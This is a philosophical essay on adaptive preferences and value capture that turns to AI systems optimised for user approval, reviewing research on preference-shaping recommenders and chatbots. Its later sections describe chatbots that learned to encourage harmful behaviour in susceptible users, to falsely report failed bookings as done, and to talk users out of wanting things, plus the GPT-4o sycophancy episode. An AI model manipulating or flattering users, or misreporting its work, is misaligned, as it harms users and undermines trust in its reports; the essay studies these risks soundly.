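The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person in prospect and still track her good once she has it. Suppose a musical girl grows up in a town that teaches only boys to play the violin. She becomes a dressmaker instead, and comes to love the work. When she is forty, someone offers to retrain her as a violinist. Her options might look like this:

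| | Well-being as a dressmaker | Well-being as a violinist |
|---|---|---|
| At ten, if the town would teach her | 7 | 9 |
| At forty, after adapting | 7 | 4 |

At ten, she would be better off learning the violin, but by forty she would be better off keeping her shop, because she now loves dressmaking and no longer cares much for the violin. So the town should start teaching girls the violin, and the person who wants to retrain the dressmaker should leave her alone. Her contentment doesn't show that the rule was harmless. Celie, by contrast, would be better off leaving her husband even after years of adapting to him.

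If adaptation isn't always bad, we need some idea of what forming preferences well involves. Rosati starts from the fact that people have limited means and only one life, so they can't satisfy all their preferences. As beings capable of autonomy, they have to arrange their aims in a coherent, stable order that appeals to them. By doing this, they develop a conception of their own good.

Rosati's account suggests that people can go wrong in forming their preferences even when nobody has deceived them. Quoyle, for example, adopted aims that he could never achieve and that made him hate himself, so he had nothing attractive to build a life around. The account also suggests that a good upbringing should give children the ability to revise and order their own aims, as well as some tastes to start with. The housewife is again the hard case, because her aims are coherent and stable and may appeal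 to her. To find fault with them on this account, we would have to show that her upbringing left her unable to form any others.

### Friends, teachers, parents and advertisers

When someone else changes a person's tastes, it matters whether she agreed to it, whether she knows how it works, whether she can undo it and who is meant to benefit. Typical cases look roughly like this:

| Who changes the taste | Consent | Openness | Reversibility | Whose ends it serves |
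|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person herself | Yes, without knowing the result | High | She can usually stop | Her own |
| A teacher | Yes, to the course if not to all its effects | Usually high | She can leave, but some effects last | Mostly the student's |
| A parent | None at first, more with age | Grows with the child's understanding | Low | Ideally the child's, often the family's too |
| An advertiser | Rarely, to the change itself | Often low | Easier to stop buying than to stop wanting | Mainly the seller's |

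People who consent to a change of taste can't fully know beforehand what they are consenting to. Callard's music student can agree to take the class, but she can't yet grasp what she is agreeing to value. So it helps if she can keep renewing her consent as she learns more, as Clara does each time she buys a single ticket. Small children can't meaningfully consent, and childhood can't be repeated, so parents need to be especially careful about whose ends they serve. Parents' love isn't a sufficient safeguard, since the housewife's parents loved her.

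Clara's colleague differs from an advertiser most clearly in being open about the influence. Colburn borrows two examples from the philosopher Roger Crisp. In one, a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and people in the audience find that they want ice cream in the interval. In the other, an advertiser links a cosmetic called Pongo Peach to customers' unconscious desire for adventure. Crisp asks whether anyone would buy it if the advert asked whether they had a sense of adventure and told them, if so, to use this brand. The link looks silly once stated. But the colleague can tell Clara exactly why they are playing the quartet again without making the training any less effective.

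Colburn's test misses some influences that people might object to, because some influences are kept secret even though they would work without secrecy. For example, Cutting's lectures might have shifted his students' taste in paintings just as much if he had announced the plan, but the students could still reasonably complain that he hadn't told them.

The motives of whoever encourages a new taste don't settle whether it is good for the person who acquires it. An opera house that runs free talks for beginners wants to sell tickets, and its audience may still benefit enormously. Motives matter more when the interests of the two sides diverge. If Clara were miserable by January, a friend would suggest that she give up opera, while the opera house would profit as long as she kept paying. The owner of a recommender system that earns money from her attention would have a similar incentive to keep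 her using it.

Celie and Quoyle both get help from people who change their outlooks without taking over their decisions. Celie watches Sophia, the wife of her husband's grown son, stand up to him, and later becomes close to Shug Avery, a singer who doesn't tolerate abuse either. By the time Celie leaves, she can see for herself that she deserves better, and nobody had to convince her beforehand. Quoyle's aunt persuades him to move to Newfoundland, where he makes friends and finds that he is good at writing a newspaper column. These are novels, so they show only that such a change is possible. Celie's story also shows that waiting for it can be harmful, because her husband goes on abusing her while her outlook slowly changes.

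### Values off the rack

A person can also lose control of her values without anyone setting out to change them. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a couple, John and Shelley, who wore Fitbits on a long European holiday with an old friend. They refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and cancelled dinners because they hadn't met their daily step goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

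In *value capture*, someone whose values are rich, subtle or still developing enters a setting that presents a simplified version of them, often a number. Then "the simplified version takes over," as Nguyen says in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), and it dominates her reasoning without her adapting it to herself. Using a step count as a rough guide to health isn't value capture, as long as the person sometimes checks whether walking more is making her feel better. But someone can still describe her values in the old way after a number has taken over. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about wisdom while judging each of her articles by its citation count.

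Nguyen's main evidence comes from a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the law school rankings in *US News and World Report*. The ranking formula depends most on new students' grades and test scores and on graduates' employment rate. Before the rankings, some schools specialised in legal research, some in corporate law and some in serving the local community, so applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most applicants in the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder studied seemed to care directly about getting into the "best" school. People who discuss law schools online may care more about rank than other applicants do. Some of those in the study were also being sensible, since employers look at rankings too. But even a sensible applicant has reason to ask whether the top school teaches the kind of law she wants to practise.

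People often agree to value capture. They buy a Fitbit because they want the extra motivation, and Nguyen is undecided about whether the result violates their autonomy. Nguyen objects that ready-made values tend to fit people badly, even when people consent to them. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, Nguyen argues that we improve our values by trying them out and noticing whether they leave us engaged or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, trying to advance up the standard difficulty scale led to exhaustion and dread. Looking for elegant climbs and trying to move delicately on them worked much better. A number that an institution uses to compare thousands of people can't be adjusted to suit each of them in this way.

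A friend's influence usually leaves more room for adjustment. Nguyen learned to love jazz from a friend, who would have been disappointed if, ten years later, Nguyen had valued exactly the same things in it. Clara's colleague should hope for something similar. If the colleague instead gave her an app that awarded a point for every opera she finished, she might start choosing short operas to earn points faster.

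A value can also fit someone's circumstances too well. Celie's low expectations suited her marriage because they helped her endure it. She would have done better with the crude, ready-made rule that nobody is allowed to hit her, because she couldn't have adjusted it to suit her husband. Nguyen could reply that Celie's experience gave her plenty of evidence that something was wrong. It did, but she had learned not to trust that evidence, and tailoring our values to our experience works only if we take our own reactions seriously.

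### Can anyone leave a person's tastes alone?

Mill thought that experienced judges could tell us which pleasures are better, but he didn't want them to impose those pleasures on anyone. *On Liberty* argues that an adult's own good is a reason to try to persuade him, but not to force him. People usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, and outsiders are often too confident. The parents who sent their daughter to the school for subservience presumably thought they were improving her. Overruling someone can also harm them. Part of Celie's trouble is her low opinion of herself, and a rescuer who ignored what she said would give her another reason for it.

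Defenders of intervention can reply that nobody's tastes develop without outside influence. Hawkins retells the housewife's childhood without the school or the punishments. Her parents simply value female subservience, she trusts them, and she grows up valuing it too. Her community would consider this an ordinary upbringing. Parents who tried to stay neutral would only give schoolfriends and shops more influence, and sellers spend a great deal of money making people want things. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges partly on the similar grounds that somebody has to arrange the food in the cafeteria, and any arrangement will affect what people eat.

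This reply refutes the idea that a parent or a cafeteria manager could have no influence, but it doesn't show that every kind of influence is equally acceptable. Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't entitle people to impose more of it deliberately. The reply is also weaker for adults than for children. A child has to get her first tastes from somewhere, whereas Clara already has an outlook from which she can consider her colleague's offer and turn it down. Someone overrides her judgement by forcing the change on her, or by bypassing that outlook so that she never gets to consider the change.

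In some of the most urgent cases, others can help a person without judging her tastes. The police can arrest Celie's husband for beating her without deciding whether she values her life correctly. The housewife's community could make sure women get enough to eat without persuading her that she deserves it, and she might find it easier to think about her place in the world after a few months of proper meals. She might still choose to obey her husband. People who care about her could then tell her what they think and help her leave if she changes her mind, but they would need a much stronger reason to take the decision away from her.

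Clara's colleague has far less reason to interfere. If Clara gives up after thirty operas and says she prefers the dance band, the colleague can tell her she is missing something, lend her another recording and ask again next year. But the colleague can't falsely tell her that the dance hall has closed, even though the lie might work. Clara might decide, like the fox, that she had never cared much for dancing, and come to love opera instead. She would then be relying on a lie that her colleague would have to keep up every Friday.

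## What happens when a system is optimised for what users want?

Clara's colleague at least has to persuade her. Suppose she instead lets a streaming app choose her music in the evenings, and the company trains the app to get the highest ratings it can from her. The app can do this by finding music she likes, but also by changing her tastes so that they are easier to satisfy. If she came to love whatever is cheapest to stream, her ratings would rise, and the company would count her as well served.

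An app like this is a *preference-shaping system*, one whose actions change what its users later want. Other examples include chatbots and recommender systems, which choose the posts, songs or videos that each user sees. This influence doesn't have to be intended by any engineer, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned high scores, and that may include changing the user. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may score higher by soothing her worries about her health than by reminding her to eat vegetables. Alice then eats fast food without guilt and really is satisfied, much like someone who has been through a mild version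 of the desire machine.

### A reward function that can change

Engineers often model a task like the assistant's as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed *reward function* scores the step. Training looks for a *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total score. If the scores represent a person's preferences, using a fixed reward function means assuming that those preferences never change.

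Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the outside world, and A is the set of actions the system can take. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how she rates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function, T, gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, so the system's actions can change the person as well as her surroundings. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, so Clara can give the same evening one score when she is bored and another when she loves opera.

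For each θ, we can ask which policy would be best if that version of the person scored every step. If some policy is best according to every version she could become, the system should follow it. Otherwise, the decision process is *normatively ambiguous*. More data about the user wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because in this model we already know all her reward functions and how the system's actions would change them. Treating θ as one more feature of the world, with a single reward function, wouldn't remove it either, because someone would still have to decide which version of her scores each step. Pettigrew answers that question by giving each self a weight.

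### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He rates the two actions like this:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
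| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the ratings that Bob gives at each step, in whatever state he is then in. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 for the first step and 100 for each of the others:

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

This is more than 10H whenever H is greater than about 2.2. With two steps, influencing Bob earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. With three steps, influencing him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30, and the gap keeps growing as the *horizon*, the number of steps that the system takes into account, gets longer. Over ten steps, the totals depend on who does the scoring:

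| Who scores the steps | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |

The first two rows make the case normatively ambiguous. The third is closest to how companies train recommender systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Companies usually count each click when it happens, so it reflects what the user wants at that moment.

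One might object that if Bob loathes the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, his first rating should be far lower than −100, and lower still if he would remain one for longer. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings to compensate, and the two Bobs could go on exaggerating their ratings for ever. But Bob may not be exaggerating to get his way. He may simply care about what he becomes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent such meta-preferences explicitly, because its reward functions score the system's actions and their results in the world, but not the change from one reward function to another.

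### The same numbers at the opera

Carroll and colleagues then apply the same numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once exercise has given her energy, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Nudging her might be paternalistic, but it seems much less objectionable than turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and many people would approve of it.

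The numbers also fit an acquired taste. Suppose Clara's app can play her either opera or her usual dance tunes. At first she rates an evening of dance tunes at 10 and an evening of opera at −100. After one opera she acquires the taste, and from then on she rates opera at 100 and an evening without it at −100. An app that adds up her ratings as they come in will play opera from the first night if it plans over more than two evenings. In reality the taste would take longer to acquire, but adding more dull evenings to the example would only mean that the app had to plan further ahead to choose opera. The app seems to be doing what Clara's colleague was trying to do for her, whereas influencing Bob looked like manipulation.

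If influence is wrong in Bob's case and right in Clara's, a rule based only on the structure of the decision process cannot be correct about both, because one that protects Bob will also keep Clara from opera.

One could object that the model leaves out what makes the two cases different. Bob's new ratings probably rest on false beliefs, and the model doesn't separate beliefs from tastes. Clara may also have asked for the opera. With these facts added, the cases would no longer have the same structure. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant or reliably separate people's preferences from their beliefs and biases. The objection seems right in principle, but it implies that ratings alone aren't enough. Checking for false beliefs also wouldn't catch every bad influence, since an app could teach Clara to love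 slot machines without telling her anything untrue.

### Locking in the first preferences

One remedy is to count only the preferences a person has at the start. This protects Bob if he is in his natural state when the system learns what he likes. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the system's best policy is to show him conspiracy theories for ever. If he lost interest in them, its best policy would be to draw him back in, whatever he now wanted. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every few months might not help, because a system that had kept him as he was would get the same answer each time.

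A further example involves tastes that people acquire by practice. A player and a robot share a kitchen in a cooking game, where one job is to put onions into pots and the other is to deliver the finished soup. The number θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the player cares about the onion job as opposed to deliveries. Doing either job makes her like it more:

After an onion: new θ = (1 + θ)/2

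After a delivery: new θ = θ/2

A player who starts at 0 cares only about deliveries, but a single onion would move her to 0.5. A robot that maximises her initial preferences therefore has an incentive to block her way to the onions, even when adding one would improve the team's score. A robot that maximises her ratings as they come in has an incentive to make her like onions, because each soup takes three onions but only one delivery, which gives a player who likes onions more to enjoy. It might block the plates until she gave in and learned to like the onion job.

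A system that counts only a person's initial preferences can also produce a change that the person will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. A system that maximised his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate every further step at −10.

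### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give a system whose users may change. In the table, Bob starts in his natural state and the system looks more than two steps ahead, except under myopic reward:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as he is at each step | He becomes a conspiracy theorist | It pays to turn people into those who give higher ratings |
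| Final reward | The person as he is at the end | He becomes a conspiracy theorist | No earlier self has any say |
| Initial reward | The person as he is at the start | The system leaves him alone | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the system | The system leaves him alone | It can't help people become better than they would have been anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person as he is at each step, provided that he develops just as he would have without the system | The system leaves him alone | It rules out good influence as well as bad |
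| Myopic reward | The person as he is now, for the next step only | The system leaves him alone | It misses long-term costs and benefits |
| Privileged reward | One version of him that the designer considers correct | It depends on the version | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version he could become | The system leaves him alone | Often nothing but inaction is allowed |

Lengthening the horizon over which a system optimises reward removes the incentive for some kinds of influence and creates it for others. Myopic reward gives a system no incentive to manipulate Bob, because influencing him increases reward only later. But such a system will keep serving clickbait, which users rate highly at first even though it later leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations. A system with a longer horizon may stop serving it, which Carroll and colleagues mention as one reason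 why YouTube explored longer horizons.

Of the eight, only privileged reward could protect Bob and still get Diana off the sofa, because the designer could choose the natural Bob and the energetic Diana. The designer would then have to justify each choice, and would face the same difficulty as the theorists who tried to say what an idealised Celie would want.

The final objective, ParetoUD, avoids choosing a favourite version. It permits influence, but only if no version of the person would rather have had the system do nothing. Carroll and colleagues call a policy π *unambiguously desirable* if

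EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the total rating that version θ would expect to give, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. From the policies that pass, the system picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, which means that no other passing policy is better for one version without being worse for another. An app could teach Clara to read music on these terms if even a Clara with no interest in learning rated the lessons no lower than her usual evenings.

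This test always permits doing nothing but requires unanimous approval for anything else. In his natural state, Bob loses 110 each time the system shows him a conspiracy theory, so he vetoes even one. But the test is also likely to rule out any taste that takes some boredom to acquire. A Clara who is bored by opera vetoes the first dull evening for the same reason as Bob, and Emily, the child who wants only cartoons and ice cream, vetoes school.

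The test also gives a veto to every version of a person that the system could produce, including versions that it never will. If an app had the power to make Clara hate all music, the Clara who hated music could veto tonight's playlist. A system with more power to change people is therefore allowed to do less. This caution is sensible, but it could stop a powerful system from helping in harmless ways. It is also unclear what doing nothing means for a social media feed, which has to show posts in some order. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if doing nothing is the only policy that passes, designers might reconsider whether to build the system at all.

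### Changed clicks and changed tastes

These examples show what could happen, but not whether real systems change anyone's tastes. Companies usually infer what users like from their behaviour, but Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that behaviour can create new preferences as well as reveal old ones. Still, Clara's clicks can't show whether an app has changed her tastes, just as her attendance at the opera couldn't show whether she had come to like it. She may click on a video only because it is at the top of the page.

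People also click on things they say they don't want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed and the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them. The users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each of these.

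Users rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings typically vary). But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. So the algorithm held users' attention partly with political tweets that they valued less.

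When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan. It became less partisan mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same.

The study compared feeds at a single point in time, so it could show a gap between what people click on and what they say they want, but not a change in either. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant lasting effects on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. Political hostility isn't a taste, but the result is a reason not to assume that feeds can easily change their users.

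### Chatbots that train on approval

Chatbot developers can also train their models directly on users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the users described a temptation, such as drug use, and some of them approved if the chatbot encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users approved of encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it.

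Another setting comes closer to making users easier to satisfy. Simulated users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. The chatbot first learned to claim falsely that the booking had gone through. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, it learned to put users off travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Someone who no longer wants the trip has no failed booking to complain about, just as Elster's fox doesn't miss the grapes. The experiment shows what a chatbot can learn in training, but because the researchers decided in advance what would please the simulated users, it doesn't show how real people would respond.

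OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited such behaviour. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company sided with the users. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began a full rollback on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

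In this case, users' approval helped change the model. Nothing in OpenAI's account shows that the model changed what users liked, and many of them presumably enjoyed being agreed with long before they tried the model.

Flattery can change people's judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, thought its answers were better and were more inclined to use it again. The study measured beliefs and intentions after one conversation, so it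 doesn't show that anyone acquired a new taste for flattery, though someone who has just been told she was right may be less interested in a second opinion.

### Wanting more and liking less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that comes closer to measuring a change in what people want. The trial distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure a person gets from something, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but Parfit's addict wants each dose intensely and gets no pleasure from it.

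For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Each was randomly assigned one of five versions, which the researchers had made by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and tried to build a relationship, while the cold ones were formal and distant. At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

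Wanting didn't fall in the same way. The main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended. It averaged 6 points higher for the warm versions, and it rose over the month. People who had used a warm version also ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation, and a month later the warm versions had made no detectable difference to this inclination, which suggests the effect depends on repeated use. The warm versions produced no detectable benefit to emotional or social health.

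About 23% of people in the month-long trial came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Warmth explains only a small part of this, since giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would lead to about one more person showing this pattern.

This is better evidence of changed wants than a count of clicks, but it has gaps. Sadness at parting may show fondness rather than craving, and most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. People also may not act on an intention to seek companionship. When the researchers let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, 44% did, but the warm and cold versions didn't differ reliably on average. The researchers also chose how warm each version was, so the trial doesn't show that training for approval would produce the same effect.

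It does suggest how that could happen. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on people's preferences in single conversations, which is when warmth is most appealing. Moderately warm versions were the most engaging and produced the most attachment. The typical model released in 2025 was already just over halfway from neutral to that level of warmth.

The cold versions' engagement ratings rose by about 0.19 points per session, while the warm versions' ratings fell by 0.17. If both trends continued in a straight line, which nobody has tested, the cold versions would catch up after about 11 more sessions. A developer who compared only first conversations would miss these trends. Similarly, an app that relied on Clara's ratings of her first three operas would not play her a fourth.

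## How could a system influence tastes without taking over the user's judgement?

Suppose Clara tells her music app that she would like to enjoy opera by next autumn. The company has thousands of recordings, a chatbot that can explain them and a record of every song she has skipped. The app could play one short aria among her dance tunes, then two, then a whole act. If it played too much opera in the first week, she might cancel her subscription. A good rule against manipulation would still let the app help a willing listener like Clara, and several researchers have tried to formulate one.

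### Asking for permission

A system could ask people how they want to change. Franklin and colleagues argue that any ethics of preference change must take account of meta-preferences. They also discuss *preference-change preferences*, which concern the method of change. Clara's wish to love opera is a meta-preference, and her wish to get there by listening, without the app hiding her dance tunes, is a preference-change preference. The changing-reward model represented neither kind of wish, which is one reason it couldn't distinguish Clara's case from Bob's.

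Clara's permission would also help the app interpret her behaviour. Suppose she skips an aria late one night because she is tired. An app that learned only from skips would treat this as evidence that she dislikes opera, while one that also took account of her request would play her another aria on Saturday. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Clara typed her request on a whim and has skipped every aria for three months, the app should at least ask whether she still means it.

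Franklin and colleagues argue that treating calm reflection with all the facts as the ideal way to determine what a user wants is itself a meta-preference, since some people feel that their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments. This is plausible for music, where many people would trust what moves them at a concert over what they tick on a settings page.

Some evidence suggests that people dislike influence they haven't asked for. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed survey answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. About 18% opposed AI that influences its users, and fewer than 1% wanted it. The category also includes biased AI, so some of these people were objecting to political slant and may not mind an app that suggests Verdi. The survey also didn't ask directly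 about influence, so we can't infer that the others would accept it. But respondents often distinguished between what AI should do by default and what it should do on request, which is the distinction a permission rule needs.

Asking permission still doesn't help people who would benefit from a change but can't see why they would want it (the horizon problem). A company can also influence the user's answer, for example by asking "Ready to grow your taste?" above a large green button when she only wants to reach her playlist. Even a sincere request leaves a lot open. Clara asked to enjoy opera but didn't say how much of her pleasure in dancing she would give up for it.

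### Five limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limits on how a system may change its users. They build on the changing-reward model but divide a person's preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of her identity, and abstract values. They track her beliefs separately. They also distinguish the algorithm's actions, such as playing an aria, from the design of the interaction, such as where the skip button is. The system tries to maximise an estimate of the person's well-being over an entire period, but it may use only policies that satisfy five constraints.

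*Inner coherence* limits how much conflict builds up between the layers. Clara's training would create some, because she wants to love opera and also wants to turn it off, so the limit would have to be loose enough to allow a dull winter. But the app could also remove the conflict by persuading her to give up her ambition. Kanwal and Tran want systems to help people align their everyday choices with their deeper commitments, but their measure counts only the disagreement, so the score would improve whichever layer changed to end it.

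*Reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied the person would be when she looks back at the end of the period. The test is whether she would then prefer that events had gone differently in some readily available way. The app passes if Clara has come to love opera and thinks the winter was worth it.

*Bounded influence* limits how far the system may move her preferences from where they would otherwise have been.

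*Epistemic integrity* requires that factual errors in the beliefs that shape the user's preferences don't increase, on average, from one step to the next. The app could explain the plot of *Rigoletto*, but it couldn't tell Clara that all her friends listen to opera if they don't. Kanwal and Tran apply this constraint only to matters of fact, so it wouldn't stop the app from creating a taste by repetition alone, as Cutting did when he showed students less famous paintings without comment.

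*Empowerment under uncertainty* requires the system to keep more of the person's options open when it is less sure what she wants. Those options include changing her mind, so the app should keep her old playlists easy to find. Kanwal and Tran don't give a formula for this constraint. The constraint might favour opera lessons, since a trained ear gives Clara more to choose from, while bounded influence counts against them.

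Kanwal and Tran call all five constraints meta-preferences. This is a little misleading, because designers would set them and a particular user might not share them. Clara, for example, might be happy for her tastes to change faster than the designers allow.

### How much influence is too much?

Kanwal and Tran measure influence by comparing the policy the system follows, π, with a baseline policy, π₀:

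Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here θ_t stands for the person's preferences at time t, E for the average over the ways things might turn out, and d for a measure of distance. So Δ(t) is the gap between her expected preferences under the two policies. The constraint has two parts:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

B is a total budget for influence up to the final time T, and δ_max is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

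Suppose we rate Clara's liking for opera from 0 to 10. It starts at 2, and would stay there if the app left her alone. A gradual plan raises it by 1 a month until it reaches 6, and a sudden plan raises it to 6 in the first month. The gaps are:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual plan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Sudden plan | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |

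With a budget of 20 and a maximum gap of 4, the app may use the gradual plan but not the sudden one. This result depends on stopping the count at six months. If Clara still likes opera just as much in month seven, the gradual plan's total rises to 22 and exceeds the budget. To stay within it, her liking would have to fall back to 4. The formula counts a change in taste again every month it lasts, so over a long enough period it would rule out any lasting change.

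Kanwal and Tran intend the cap on the monthly gap to limit the speed of change, but it limits only the distance from the baseline. Both plans peak at a gap of 4, so any cap would allow both or forbid both. A better rule would limit how much the gap grows each month. The gap grows by 1 a month for four months under the gradual plan and by 4 at once under the sudden plan, so a monthly limit of 1 would allow the first and forbid the second. Once Clara had her new taste, keeping it would not count towards the limit.

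Comparing averages can also miss influence. If a plan had an even chance of raising Clara's liking to 4 or lowering it to 0, her expected liking would remain at 2. The formula would then give an influence of zero, even though the plan was certain to change her liking. Designers could avoid this by comparing the whole range of possible outcomes.

### Manufactured approval and protected habits

Even with better arithmetic, reflective endorsement has the weakness of judging a change by the preferences it produces. The other constraints are meant to make up for this, and they would rule out a large change or one that relied on lies. But a small, honest shift towards music that is cheaper to stream could satisfy all five constraints. If the company restarted the count each January from Clara's current tastes, it could repeat the shift every year.

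Requiring endorsement can also rule out reasonable gambles, such as training with little more than a 5% chance of success but a large enough reward. At those odds, nearly 19 out of 20 people would spend a dull winter training and fail, and many would wish they had spent it dancing. Kanwal and Tran apply the test to the actual outcome, so the app couldn't know in advance whether it was allowed to help. They mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a window of time. That would bring back the problem of how much weight to give each of Clara's selves.

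The choice of baseline matters even more. Suppose a man's phone has got him into the habit of betting every night. His liking for betting is 8 and would stay there if nobody intervened. A service that reduced it to 2 would move it 6 points from that baseline, over the limit of 4, so bounded influence would rule out the change. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline works for limiting manipulation but not for cases such as addiction, discrimination and violence, where a person's existing preferences may already be harmful.

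Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline should depend on the setting, and that in education it might be a human tutor. But suppose a good tutor would have raised Clara's liking for opera to 6 by the gradual route. The gradual plan would then count as no influence, while leaving her alone would create a gap of 4 by the fourth month. We would need to know what a good tutor would do before we could say which plan was intrusive. Kanwal and Tran accept that their framework can't avoid such judgements, but they see it as a way to make designers state them openly.

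### Who directs the change?

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann looks for a standard in how a change comes about, so that we needn't first decide whether the new taste is an improvement. Ammann argues that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones. An app that noticed Clara's early boredom and never played her another aria would not be manipulating her, but it might be preventing a change she had every right to make.

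Ammann compares several people who come to love jazz. One suspects that jazz has something to offer, goes to concerts with a friend and keeps listening through the boredom. Another joins a cult that reveres jazz and spreads the love of it through drugs and coercive persuasion. They end up with the same taste, but only the first change seems fine. Ammann thinks this is because the first person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it.

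A third person had no particular interest in jazz, but a recommender system kept playing videos about it and within weeks they were obsessed. Ammann thinks this case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Nobody forced the videos on the viewer, but the viewer didn't set out to change, and the system may have made it harder to stop and think. Clara's case would be closer to the first case if she could see the app's plan, pause it and ask for Mozart instead, and closer to the jazz case if she just left autoplay on.

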